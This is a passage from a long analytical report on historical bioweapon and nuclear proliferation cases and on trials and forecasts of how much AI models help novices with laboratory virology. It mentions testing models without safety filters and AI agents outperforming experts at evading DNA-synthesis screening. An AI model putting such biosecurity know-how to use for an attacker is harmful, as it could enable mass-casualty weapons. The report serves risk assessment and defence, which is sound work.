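Aum Shinrikyo had ample access to expertise and equipment. Its thousands of followers included graduates of some of Japan's best universities, and it had a large fortune and bought equipment legally through companies it controlled. Its status as a registered religion made the police reluctant to investigate it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a coming war would destroy most of humanity and that his followers would survive.

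People who joined Aum full-time gave it their savings and cut ties with their families. The Palestinian organisations that Hassan studied generally turned away volunteers with family responsibilities, whereas Aum accepted people with careers and prospects, then had them give up most of what they had to lose.

Asahara still had a great deal to lose, but that did not restrain him once he expected to lose it anyway. Japanese courts later found that he had ordered the Tokyo attack to disrupt a police raid he expected. The earlier condition for deterrence therefore needs correcting, because only the *extra* chance of losing the stake deters. Suppose a group's stake is worth 100 units and an attack would bring its chance of ruin to 95%. Attacking adds 95 units of expected loss if the group is otherwise safe, but only 5 if the police are already 90% likely to close it down.

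The police had missed an earlier chance to stop the sect. In June 1994 it attacked a neighbourhood in the city of Matsumoto where judges hearing a case against it were staying, and killed eight people. Detectives suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts that police raided the sect's compounds only after the Tokyo attack, and then found evidence of its part in the Matsumoto attack and in several assassinations.

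Aum also spent years trying to make biological weapons. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, its programme was the most extensive by any non-state group to have been discovered so far. Its biological attacks are not known to have made anyone ill, but Bleek found that repeated failure did not discourage the sect.

Aum kept trying, so how reassuring its failures are depends on why it failed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a group that tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. But if every attempt fails because the group keeps lacking the same necessary skill, ten attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one.

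### Why information is not capability

One explanation is that Aum lacked tacit knowledge, skill that documents do not convey. A recipe can list the ingredients of bread, but a beginner still has to learn how the dough should feel, usually by working beside an experienced baker. At the launch of a study of Aum, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig said growing bacteria likewise takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). He thought a trained chemist could rely much more on written instructions. The study, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), used insiders' accounts to describe the sect's difficulties.

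Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, extended this idea from individuals to organisations. In her account, even an expert recruit is of limited use alone, because a weapons programme needs many kinds of skill and the people who have them must teach one another. Whether they do depends on how managers organise the work and whether colleagues trust each other. She found obstacles to this sharing of skills in both the large American and Soviet programmes and the small ones run by South Africa and Aum. Secret programmes suffer most, because their members cannot freely discuss problems with one another or with outsiders.

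If she is right, only a small share of the people who read a dangerous result become able to use it in an attack. A ban also does some good even when a government breaks it, because the government must then work in secret. And shutting down a team may do lasting damage to a programme, even if every document survives.

The Strategist argues that Aum could have killed tens of thousands of people with "perhaps only a little more time or luck". This is hard to reconcile with the sect's repeated failures with biological weapons, which suggest a deeper problem than bad luck. The claim is more plausible for the chemical programme, which had already killed people twice.

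Analysts also disagree about whether tacit knowledge will remain an obstacle. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that each new tool would let untrained attackers succeed, and an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs treats the warnings about AI as more of the same. It argues that the main obstacles were tacit knowledge and the difficulty of combining different kinds of work, rather than a lack of technology. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches there, believes AI does not remove the barrier because new tools require new expertise.

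The poor record of earlier predictions justifies only limited scepticism. Unlike a paper, an AI system can respond to a description of what went wrong, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. Aum had no such help, so we cannot tell from its failures how much difference that help would have made.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In February 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

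The FBI relied partly on genetic tests linking the anthrax in the letters to a stock that Ivins kept. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. It found the genetic results consistent with the FBI's account but thought the Justice Department had overstated their strength. The committee did not examine the other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, or judge whether he was guilty. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a large settlement.

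If the FBI was right, the attacker had a two-decade career, a family and the respect of his colleagues, and none of this stopped him. Investigators thought he feared the end of the vaccine research that had occupied much of his working life, and hoped an attack would revive demand for it. If so, his stake in the research was part of his motive, and he, like Asahara, attacked when he expected to lose what he valued.

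Ivins had also passed the Army's checks. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later reviewed his medical records with a judge's permission, and found a long history of mental illness that should have kept him from work with anthrax. The panel already knew whom the FBI blamed, so although its finding suggests that better vetting could have prevented the attack, warning signs are far less useful in advance. If one in 10,000 cleared scientists is dangerous, and 90% of dangerous scientists and 5% of harmless ones show the signs, acting on those signs would remove more than 550 harmless people for each dangerous one.

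Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion is less reassuring in this case, because an insider already has the tacit knowledge that an outsider would struggle to acquire. Restricting a technology to approved laboratories reduces the number of people with access, but those who remain are the most capable. In response to the letters, Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence and many more laboratories began to study dangerous microbes, which enlarged this group. If the FBI was wrong and the attacker was an outsider, the implications might be worse, because someone overcame the technical obstacles without working in such a laboratory and was never identified.

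### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union was among the first countries to join the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and took effect in 1975. It then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many with better pay and housing than ordinary Soviet scientists. Exposure would have damaged the government's reputation, but it seemed unlikely because the convention provided for no inspectors.

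Distrust was part of the Soviet Union's motive for its biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials believed that it had continued in secret. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information that the programme was continuing. If Garthoff was right, this deception helped justify the Soviet programme, though nobody knows how much it influenced Soviet leaders, whose military had its own reasons for wanting the weapons.

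Secrecy also protected the programme from discovery after an accident. In 1979 a release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Foreign researchers could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, when they confirmed that the laboratory was the source.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and he allowed their experts to visit several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors found strong signs of weapons work, but their hosts denied doing any.

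A Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, visited American sites in return that December. Alibek later wrote that the trip had convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report that it did. His account supports Bohr's view that openness can correct a false belief about a rival. It also shows that the correction may not spread beyond the visitors if their superiors have reasons to preserve the old belief.

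Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to each other's non-military biological sites and to work out terms for visiting military ones. Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited British and American ones, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Companies objected to showing commercial secrets to foreign officials. The Russian side complained of unequal treatment and claimed to have seen suspicious features. The governments never agreed on terms for the military visits, and the process had collapsed by the mid-1990s.

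The dispute was hard to settle because biological equipment, such as a large fermentation vessel, might be for vaccines or weapons. A distrustful visitor can therefore find grounds for suspicion in a legitimate factory. But the most important failure was political. Western grants later reached many former weapons scientists, including some who took part in Ball and Gerber's survey, while Russia's main military biological laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

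Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) argues that even this enormous Soviet programme had difficulty turning science into weapons, and calls it a case of "failed integration". A programme that wastes most of its effort can still be extremely dangerous, so this inefficiency offers only limited reassurance.

### The Khan network

Nuclear technology has spread through trusted insiders too. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job with a Dutch engineering contractor for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. His employers needed his technical and language skills, and he saw far more sensitive material than his security clearance allowed. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help build a bomb. He left the Netherlands at the end of 1975 with enrichment designs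 and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts.

Khan's knowledge of suppliers was especially useful, because Pakistan could order components from European companies instead of learning to make everything itself. This partly answers the argument about tacit knowledge, since Khan could not bring home a whole laboratory's experience but could buy some of it as finished parts. Pakistan still needed many years, a large staff and state support to build a working programme.

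Khan's motives changed over time. He began as a patriot who had watched India defeat Pakistan in 1971. From the 1980s, he and a group of European, Asian and African businessmen sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and he became rich. Historians disagree about how much Pakistan's military and political leaders knew about the sales.

Khan had a great deal to lose but was unlikely to be punished severely. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. In Pakistan he was a national hero whose work the state needed. American and British intelligence officers penetrated his network and, in October 2003, had a ship carrying parts for Libya diverted to an Italian port. The network then collapsed, and Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President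 Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He spent five years under house arrest, a mild penalty for some of the most damaging nuclear trade on record.

The case does not clearly support either side of the debate. Advocates of restriction can point out that ordinary commercial work gave Khan access to the technology, and that he passed it to others whom Urenco would never have supplied. But Urenco's owners already restricted the technology to three friendly governments, and one contractor's lax security was enough to defeat their controls.

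### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the standard example of rivals who made themselves safer by opening their nuclear programmes to each other. In the 1970s both had military governments and were secretly developing ways to enrich uranium and separate plutonium outside international inspection. Each army had plans for war against the other, and the CIA thought a dangerous nuclear competition was possible. The two governments instead moved gradually towards mutual inspection.

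| Date | Relations between the governments | Openness about nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–79 | Dispute over a dam near the Argentine border | Four attempts at a nuclear agreement fail |
| 1979–80 | Military governments settle the dispute | First nuclear cooperation agreement |
| 1983 | Argentina returns to civilian rule | Argentina tells Brazil about its enrichment plant before announcing it |
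| 1985 | Brazil returns to civilian rule | Brazil declines mutual inspection but agrees to a working group |
| 1987–88 | Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney meet repeatedly | Each visits the other's secret plants |
| 1991 | Newly elected presidents continue the policy | A treaty sets up mutual inspection |

Under the treaty, inspectors from Argentina and Brazil check plants in each other's countries (Marzo, 2025). They work for a joint agency, ABACC, which had completed 1,000 inspections by 2000 and was still operating in November 2026. Inspectors from a neighbouring country have reason to be thorough, since missing something would put their own country in danger.

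On ABACC's 30th anniversary, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, credited it with helping to end "a potential disastrous nuclear arms race". Historians who studied newly released documents are more doubtful that there was a race. In 2012 they brought former officials from Argentina and Brazil together for three days and questioned them about what they had written at the time. The research project concluded that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one (University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012)).

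In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) found no compelling evidence that Brazil held back for fear of provoking an Argentine response. Brazilian leaders did not consider Argentina's progress very threatening. Both governments were more worried about the United States, which was trying to restrict their nuclear technology. They hoped to fend off stricter international controls by reassuring each other through mutual openness.

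American pressure nevertheless helped produce the idea of mutual inspection. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) traces it to US Congressman Paul Findley, who proposed it in Buenos Aires and Brasília in 1977. Brazil rejected the plan immediately, but Argentine officials liked it and raised it with Brazil several times over the following years.

The sequence of events suggests that a political settlement made openness possible, and openness then strengthened the settlement. Four attempts at nuclear cooperation failed while the dam dispute continued, and the first agreement came within about a year of its resolution. Generals still ruled both countries at that point, so democracy cannot explain the first agreement. Scientists who had trained together abroad also knew enough about each other's work not to assume the worst. The presidents' later visits helped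 them assert control over programmes that their armed forces had run in secret.

One incident better illustrates what openness added. In 1986 and 1987, reports emerged of deep shafts at a Brazilian air force base that looked like preparations for a nuclear test. The Argentine government already knew of the site and chose not to let the discovery disrupt the talks. Without its contacts in Brazil, it might well have reacted differently, although Spektor's finding that Argentina had little fear of Brazil could also explain its patience.

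Spektor thinks that even after decades of inspection, the arrangement between Brazil and Argentina manages their mistrust rather than ending it. In the 2000s, Brazil stopped inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at a new enrichment plant, citing the danger of industrial espionage. According to a leaked American cable from 2009, Argentine officials discussed how they might respond if Brazil left ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, or developed a bomb. They mentioned building a nuclear-powered icebreaker, which would show Argentina's nuclear capability without producing a weapon.

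VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* notes that some experts doubt the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil would work elsewhere. Their doubt is reasonable, because the two countries had not fought each other in living memory, neither had a bomb, and both resented the same outside pressure. Few of the rivals that most need mutual inspection are in that position.

### Velikhov's openings

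The United States and the Soviet Union were much more dangerous rivals, so the Soviet decision to open some nuclear sites to visitors is a harder test of Bohr's theory. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, arranged most of these visits between 1986 and 1989. The American physicist Frank von Hippel worked with him and has described the visits in detail.

In August 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, and asked the United States to do the same. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) reports that the Reagan administration declined and hinted that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen marking the centenary of Bohr's birth, Velikhov suggested letting outsiders check.

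The US government would not take part, so a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, raised $1 million and recruited university seismologists. By July 1986 they were recording ground movements less than 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. They detected earthquakes but no nuclear tests.

The Soviet leadership had barely agreed to any of this. Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, had strongly opposed the visit. When Gorbachev then suggested dropping it, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." *An appreciation* (2025), an obituary by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, says the Soviet Union was willing to make the Copenhagen offer, but the Politburo argument suggests that Velikhov was acting ahead of his government. Mutual openness may therefore depend on people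 inside a closed state who will take risks for it.

Later visits tested more specific claims, confirming one American suspicion and dispelling another. In 1987, American visitors inspected a half-built radar in Siberia whose position and orientation violated a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The Soviet government began to tear it down three years later. In 1989, another group visited a laser that the Pentagon had said could attack satellites, and concluded that it could not. That July, Soviet and American scientists tried out radiation detectors on a real nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea.

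Secrecy had also kept Soviet officials ignorant of their own country's forces. Von Hippel gave diplomats in Moscow copies of a Pentagon booklet with pictures of Soviet bases made from satellite images. One of them exclaimed that the Ministry of Defence did not let them have such information. A government whose diplomats lack this information may struggle to negotiate about its weapons, or even to judge how they look to a rival.

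Von Hippel concluded at a 2025 conference on Bohr's letter that these visits "show that Bohr was right", because serious disarmament requires openness to build trust (University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025)). The sequence of events supports a weaker claim. Gorbachev took power and began changing Soviet policy before the first visit, so the visits were partly a result of political change. The measurements near the test site also failed to persuade the Reagan administration, which they were meant to reassure. It kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

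The visits mainly influenced Congress, and gave supporters of a test ban evidence that cheating could be detected. This was more useful in practice than general trust. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to larger American tests if the Soviet halt continued. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Congress passed a law that led to the end of American testing. The visits' influence on Congress suggests that openness towards an open society can work through its legislature and press even when its government is unmoved.

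The Soviet biological programme shows how selective the openness was. Pasechnik defected three months after the Black Sea experiment and revealed that Biopreparat had been operating throughout the years of the nuclear visits. The visits justified confidence about particular sites, but not about the honesty of the Soviet state as a whole.

The trust that developed was also reversible. At the same conference, Matilde Kimer described how post-Soviet transparency had gradually become "one-way tinted glass", through which the Russian state could watch its citizens but they could not see it. The cruiser from the Black Sea experiment, later renamed *Moskva*, sank in April 2022 after Ukrainian missiles hit it.

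### What a few known cases can establish

Individual cases can refute sweeping claims. Aum shows that money, education and legal access do not guarantee success with biological weapons, and Khan shows that a restricted enterprise can still leak. But a handful of famous examples is not enough to calculate how often such things happen. According to Bleek, Aum and the sender of the 2001 letters are the only two non-state actors known to have attempted biological attacks of their kind.

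Failed attempts are especially likely to go uncounted. Outsiders learned the extent of Aum's biological programme mainly because its chemical attack led to police raids. If the sect had given up in 1994, its biological failures might still be unknown.

Suppose that 50 groups attempt an attack, one succeeds, and the public learns of the success and 12 of the 49 failures. Observers would count 13 attempts with a success rate of about 8%, when the true figures are 50 and 2%. These errors cancel out in an estimate of past harm, since one attack succeeded either way, but not in a forecast of what happens if a new technology makes attacks easier. If the technology raised every group's chance of success to 20%, observers would expect two or three successful attacks from a similar set of groups, but there would be about ten.

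Restraint is even harder to study, since a scientist who decides against an attack because of a job, a family or a good friend leaves no file for investigators. The record also lacks secret programmes that nobody betrayed, so the known ones may have been unusually large, careless or unlucky in whom they hired.

The cases in favour of openness have the opposite problem, because people remember them for turning out well. A fair count would include the arrangement for visiting biological sites, which collapsed in the 1990s. It would also include India and Pakistan, which have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992 but both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and remain hostile to each other.

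Many of the witnesses also have an interest in how the story is told. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that some of the sect members interviewed were on death row. Von Hippel took part in the events he credits with helping to end the arms race. Mallea and colleagues found that former Argentine and Brazilian officials tended to describe their cooperation as smoother than the documents show, partly because the success story helps both countries resist outside inspectors.

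The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. Scientists developed modern genetic engineering in 1973, and no lone attacker or small group is known to have since started a deadly epidemic with an engineered virus. Even at Righetti's highest estimate of that risk, 1.4% a year, the chance of no such epidemic in those 53 years would have been 47%.

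## Trials and expert forecasts of what AI adds to an attacker's ability

Aum Shinrikyo had no AI system to ask when something went wrong. Researchers can test how much such help matters by giving an AI system to some beginners but not others and comparing how well the two groups do in a laboratory. If they assign people at random, the groups should be otherwise similar, so a large gap in their results is probably due to the AI.

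Researchers usually call these experiments uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the name for implying that the AI helps, and recommends that researchers state which system they tested, what outcome they measured, who the participants were and what they compared the system with. These details matter for misuse because a system that does little for a beginner may still help an expert, and one that is better than no help may be no better than a search engine.

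### A laboratory trial with beginners

The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 people internet access, and the other 77 internet access plus the leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

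The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

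Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person, and the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners complete the sequence.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group typically succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

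Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that a beginner with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have helped moderately, made no difference or even hindered beginners. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which is another reason to treat the result as tentative.

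These gains do not simply multiply across tasks, because the same people tend to succeed or fail at all of them. If they did, three tasks at 1.4 times each would make someone almost three times as likely to complete a sequence. For the core sequence as a whole, the model estimated a factor of only 1.3, again with a range that included no effect.

### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much higher success rate, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people completed the core sequence, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had raised the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For an increase from 7% to 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate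 one.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home, whereas Aum worked on biological weapons for years. An attacker with more time might get more from an AI system than the participants did, or might eventually learn the same things without it.

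A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose AI does nothing for 98 beginners in every 100 but gives the other two a 50% chance of completing the whole sequence. The average success rate would rise by just one percentage point, which this trial had almost no chance of detecting. About one time in five, a group of 77 beginners would include nobody whom AI could help. But among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the same effect would enable 200,000 more people to complete the sequence.

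Hong and colleagues looked for groups who benefited more from AI than others. They found no clear difference by reasoning ability, previous experience of biology or previous use of AI, and people who used the AI more did no better. They could make this comparison only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They also could not test how AI affects people who want to cause harm, because such people are so rare that a trial of 153 volunteers would almost certainly not include one.

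### Why the AI did not help more

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The laboratory trial suggests that results like this do not imply that beginners will soon be able to do expert work, although many people took them as a sign of it.

Part of the explanation is that beginners struggle to get a model's knowledge out of it. The o3 result came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions written by the non-profit SecureBio. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on portions of it and beginners with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, about twice as high as beginners using AI. A beginner may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong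 answer.

Beginners with AI still do much better on computer-based tasks than beginners without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as people who had only the internet. The effect in the laboratory is much smaller, as one would expect if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

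But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a paper for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reanalysed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It focused on one task that began with a planning step, which people could do entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 people appeared to have planned correctly but only 12 completed the task, so nearly four in five seemed to have failed at the laboratory work.

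According to the notebooks, however, many of these people had requested both correct and incorrect materials and then used the incorrect ones. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that bad advice accounted for much of the failure.

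Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better, so the trial's results are a poor guide to how much current models can help a beginner. Better advice should help, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the size of the effect is unknown. The Hewlett Foundation has given researchers at the University of Virginia $3.4 million to study how well test scores predict real laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

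### Help for people who already have the skills

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* distinguishes between raising the "floor" (making specialised tools usable for beginners) and raising the "ceiling" (helping experts discover new dangers). The Active Site trial tested only beginners doing established laboratory work, so it provides no evidence about whether AI could help a skilled biologist make something worse than anything that exists today.

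Skilled people may well get more out of AI, because they can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer, and already have the laboratory skills that a chatbot cannot easily teach. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training in biology may be enough to make a difference. But experts also have less to gain, because they can already do much of what the AI would help with.

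Righetti's model includes both effects. In his scenario of AI coaching, the share of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could make a virus rises from about 20% to 40%, and the share of science and engineering graduates who could do so rises from about 1% to 11%. The graduates' proportional gain is far larger, but he assumes that, without AI, each graduate is only about a tenth as likely as a doctorate holder to try in a given year.

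Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out such an attack rarely know how. AI could give them the skill they lack. Helping an expert is dangerous only if the expert wants to cause harm, as the FBI believed the sender of the anthrax letters did.

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of experts using AI in a laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from AI developers, who ask experts to write plans instead. In its 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates or similar training. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The improvement was large, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

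Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026 about a later model, Mythos 5, saying that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model could speed up work on a known agent without helping anyone invent a new one. Some of the help to well-resourced attackers may also be time saved on work they could have done anyway.

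Anthropic made both these judgements about its own product. It has a commercial reason to play down the danger, but also some reason to exaggerate it, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. Outsiders can't repeat the tests unless Anthropic gives them the version of the model without safeguards.

According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write instructions for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This shows that the models have the knowledge, but not that an attacker could use it successfully. The same article says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for precaution, but a much weaker claim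 than a finding that the models do provide such help.

The Active Site trial is more independent, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped to pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome before participants started work, so nobody could choose a more convenient one later.

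### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records of predicting other events to estimate how AI might change the chance of an actual epidemic. Its paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports their estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

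In a second survey, the institute later asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial and the risk of a large outbreak. They gave new estimates after learning the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey's results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median answers from both surveys.

| Survey | Assumption | Chance of a large epidemic in 2028 |
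|---|---|---|
| First (experts) | None | 0.3% |
| First (experts) | AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| First (experts) | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First (experts) | The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |
| Second | None, before the trial results | 0.3% |
| Second | None, after the trial results | 0.2% |
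| Second | A future trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The safeguards in the fourth row combine two policies. The first would require developers to control access to the most advanced models and make the models' protections harder to defeat. The second would require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they order. The experts thought that together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

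That strongly supports restriction, but it does not show that controlled access alone would achieve this. Controlled access fails if someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. DNA screening works whichever model an attacker has used, although AI may help people evade it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents already outperform the median expert on tests of evading screening. The forecast also assumes that all major economies make screening compulsory, which would be difficult.

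One of the survey's conditions had already come true. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do so in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%, five times their starting estimate.

There are reasons not to take the forecasts literally. The experts were imagining a world in which AI had reached this level years earlier than expected, and they may have assumed that it would also be much better at other things. A model that passes one test early may not have those other abilities. The condition about non-experts making influenza virus is much more directly relevant, and nothing in the laboratory trial suggests that AI came close to meeting it.

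The second survey supports this interpretation. Its participants began with a median risk estimate of 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. They expected 12% of the beginners without AI to complete the core sequence and 27% of those with it. After learning the true figures, 26 people lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

Specialists did not predict the trial's result especially well. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, while the median forecaster with a strong record expected 16%. The difference could partly be chance, since only 17 virologists took part. Experts had not expected high test scores so soon, and they assumed too readily that beginners could use such abilities in a laboratory. Both mistakes are reasons for caution about their estimates of something as rare as a large epidemic.

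These estimates also varied widely. In the second survey, the median was 0.3%, but a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a two-hundredfold difference. The survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so its estimates cover more than misuse.

The forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in beginners' success would only roughly double the risk, perhaps partly because their estimates included accidents. Beginners' new skills do not affect the chance of an accident in an existing laboratory or an attack by a government. They also do not change how many people want to kill, or whether a released virus spreads.

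Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's model, which excludes accidents. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without AI coaching and 0.6% with it, somewhat below his own. Because they were reviewing his report, his figures may have influenced theirs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than similar estimates from people who had not seen it.

Participants in the second survey expected little change soon. They predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice had improved, which suggests that these predictions may be too low, but only another laboratory trial can test them.

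### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a public bet on whether a biological disaster would happen. According to UnHerd, the stake was $400, and Rees would win if a single attack or accident ("bioterror or bioerror") caused a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died.

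Covid-19 then easily reached a million casualties. Rees had a good claim to have won if the virus came from a laboratory accident, and Pinker did if it passed naturally from animals to people. The deadline passed without a settlement, and Rees (2021) discussed the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article with a subheading about whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Pinker to collect the money but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

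A win for Rees would have been a warning about laboratory safety but almost no evidence about deliberate misuse. Pinker winning would not have been very informative either. Suppose one person thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%, the two main figures from the first survey. The first would expect a 99% chance of four years without a disaster, and the second a 94% chance, so four such years would barely help show which of them is right.

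## What has been observed of open and restricted AI models

During 2025 and 2026, anyone could download some of the strongest AI models, while others were available only through the companies that built them. Comparing the two groups provides some evidence about how long restriction delays attackers and how often it obstructs defenders. The comparison is rough because the groups also differ in ability, price and country of origin, and because a company can monitor its own customers but nobody can monitor everyone who downloads a model.

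### How far open models trail closed ones

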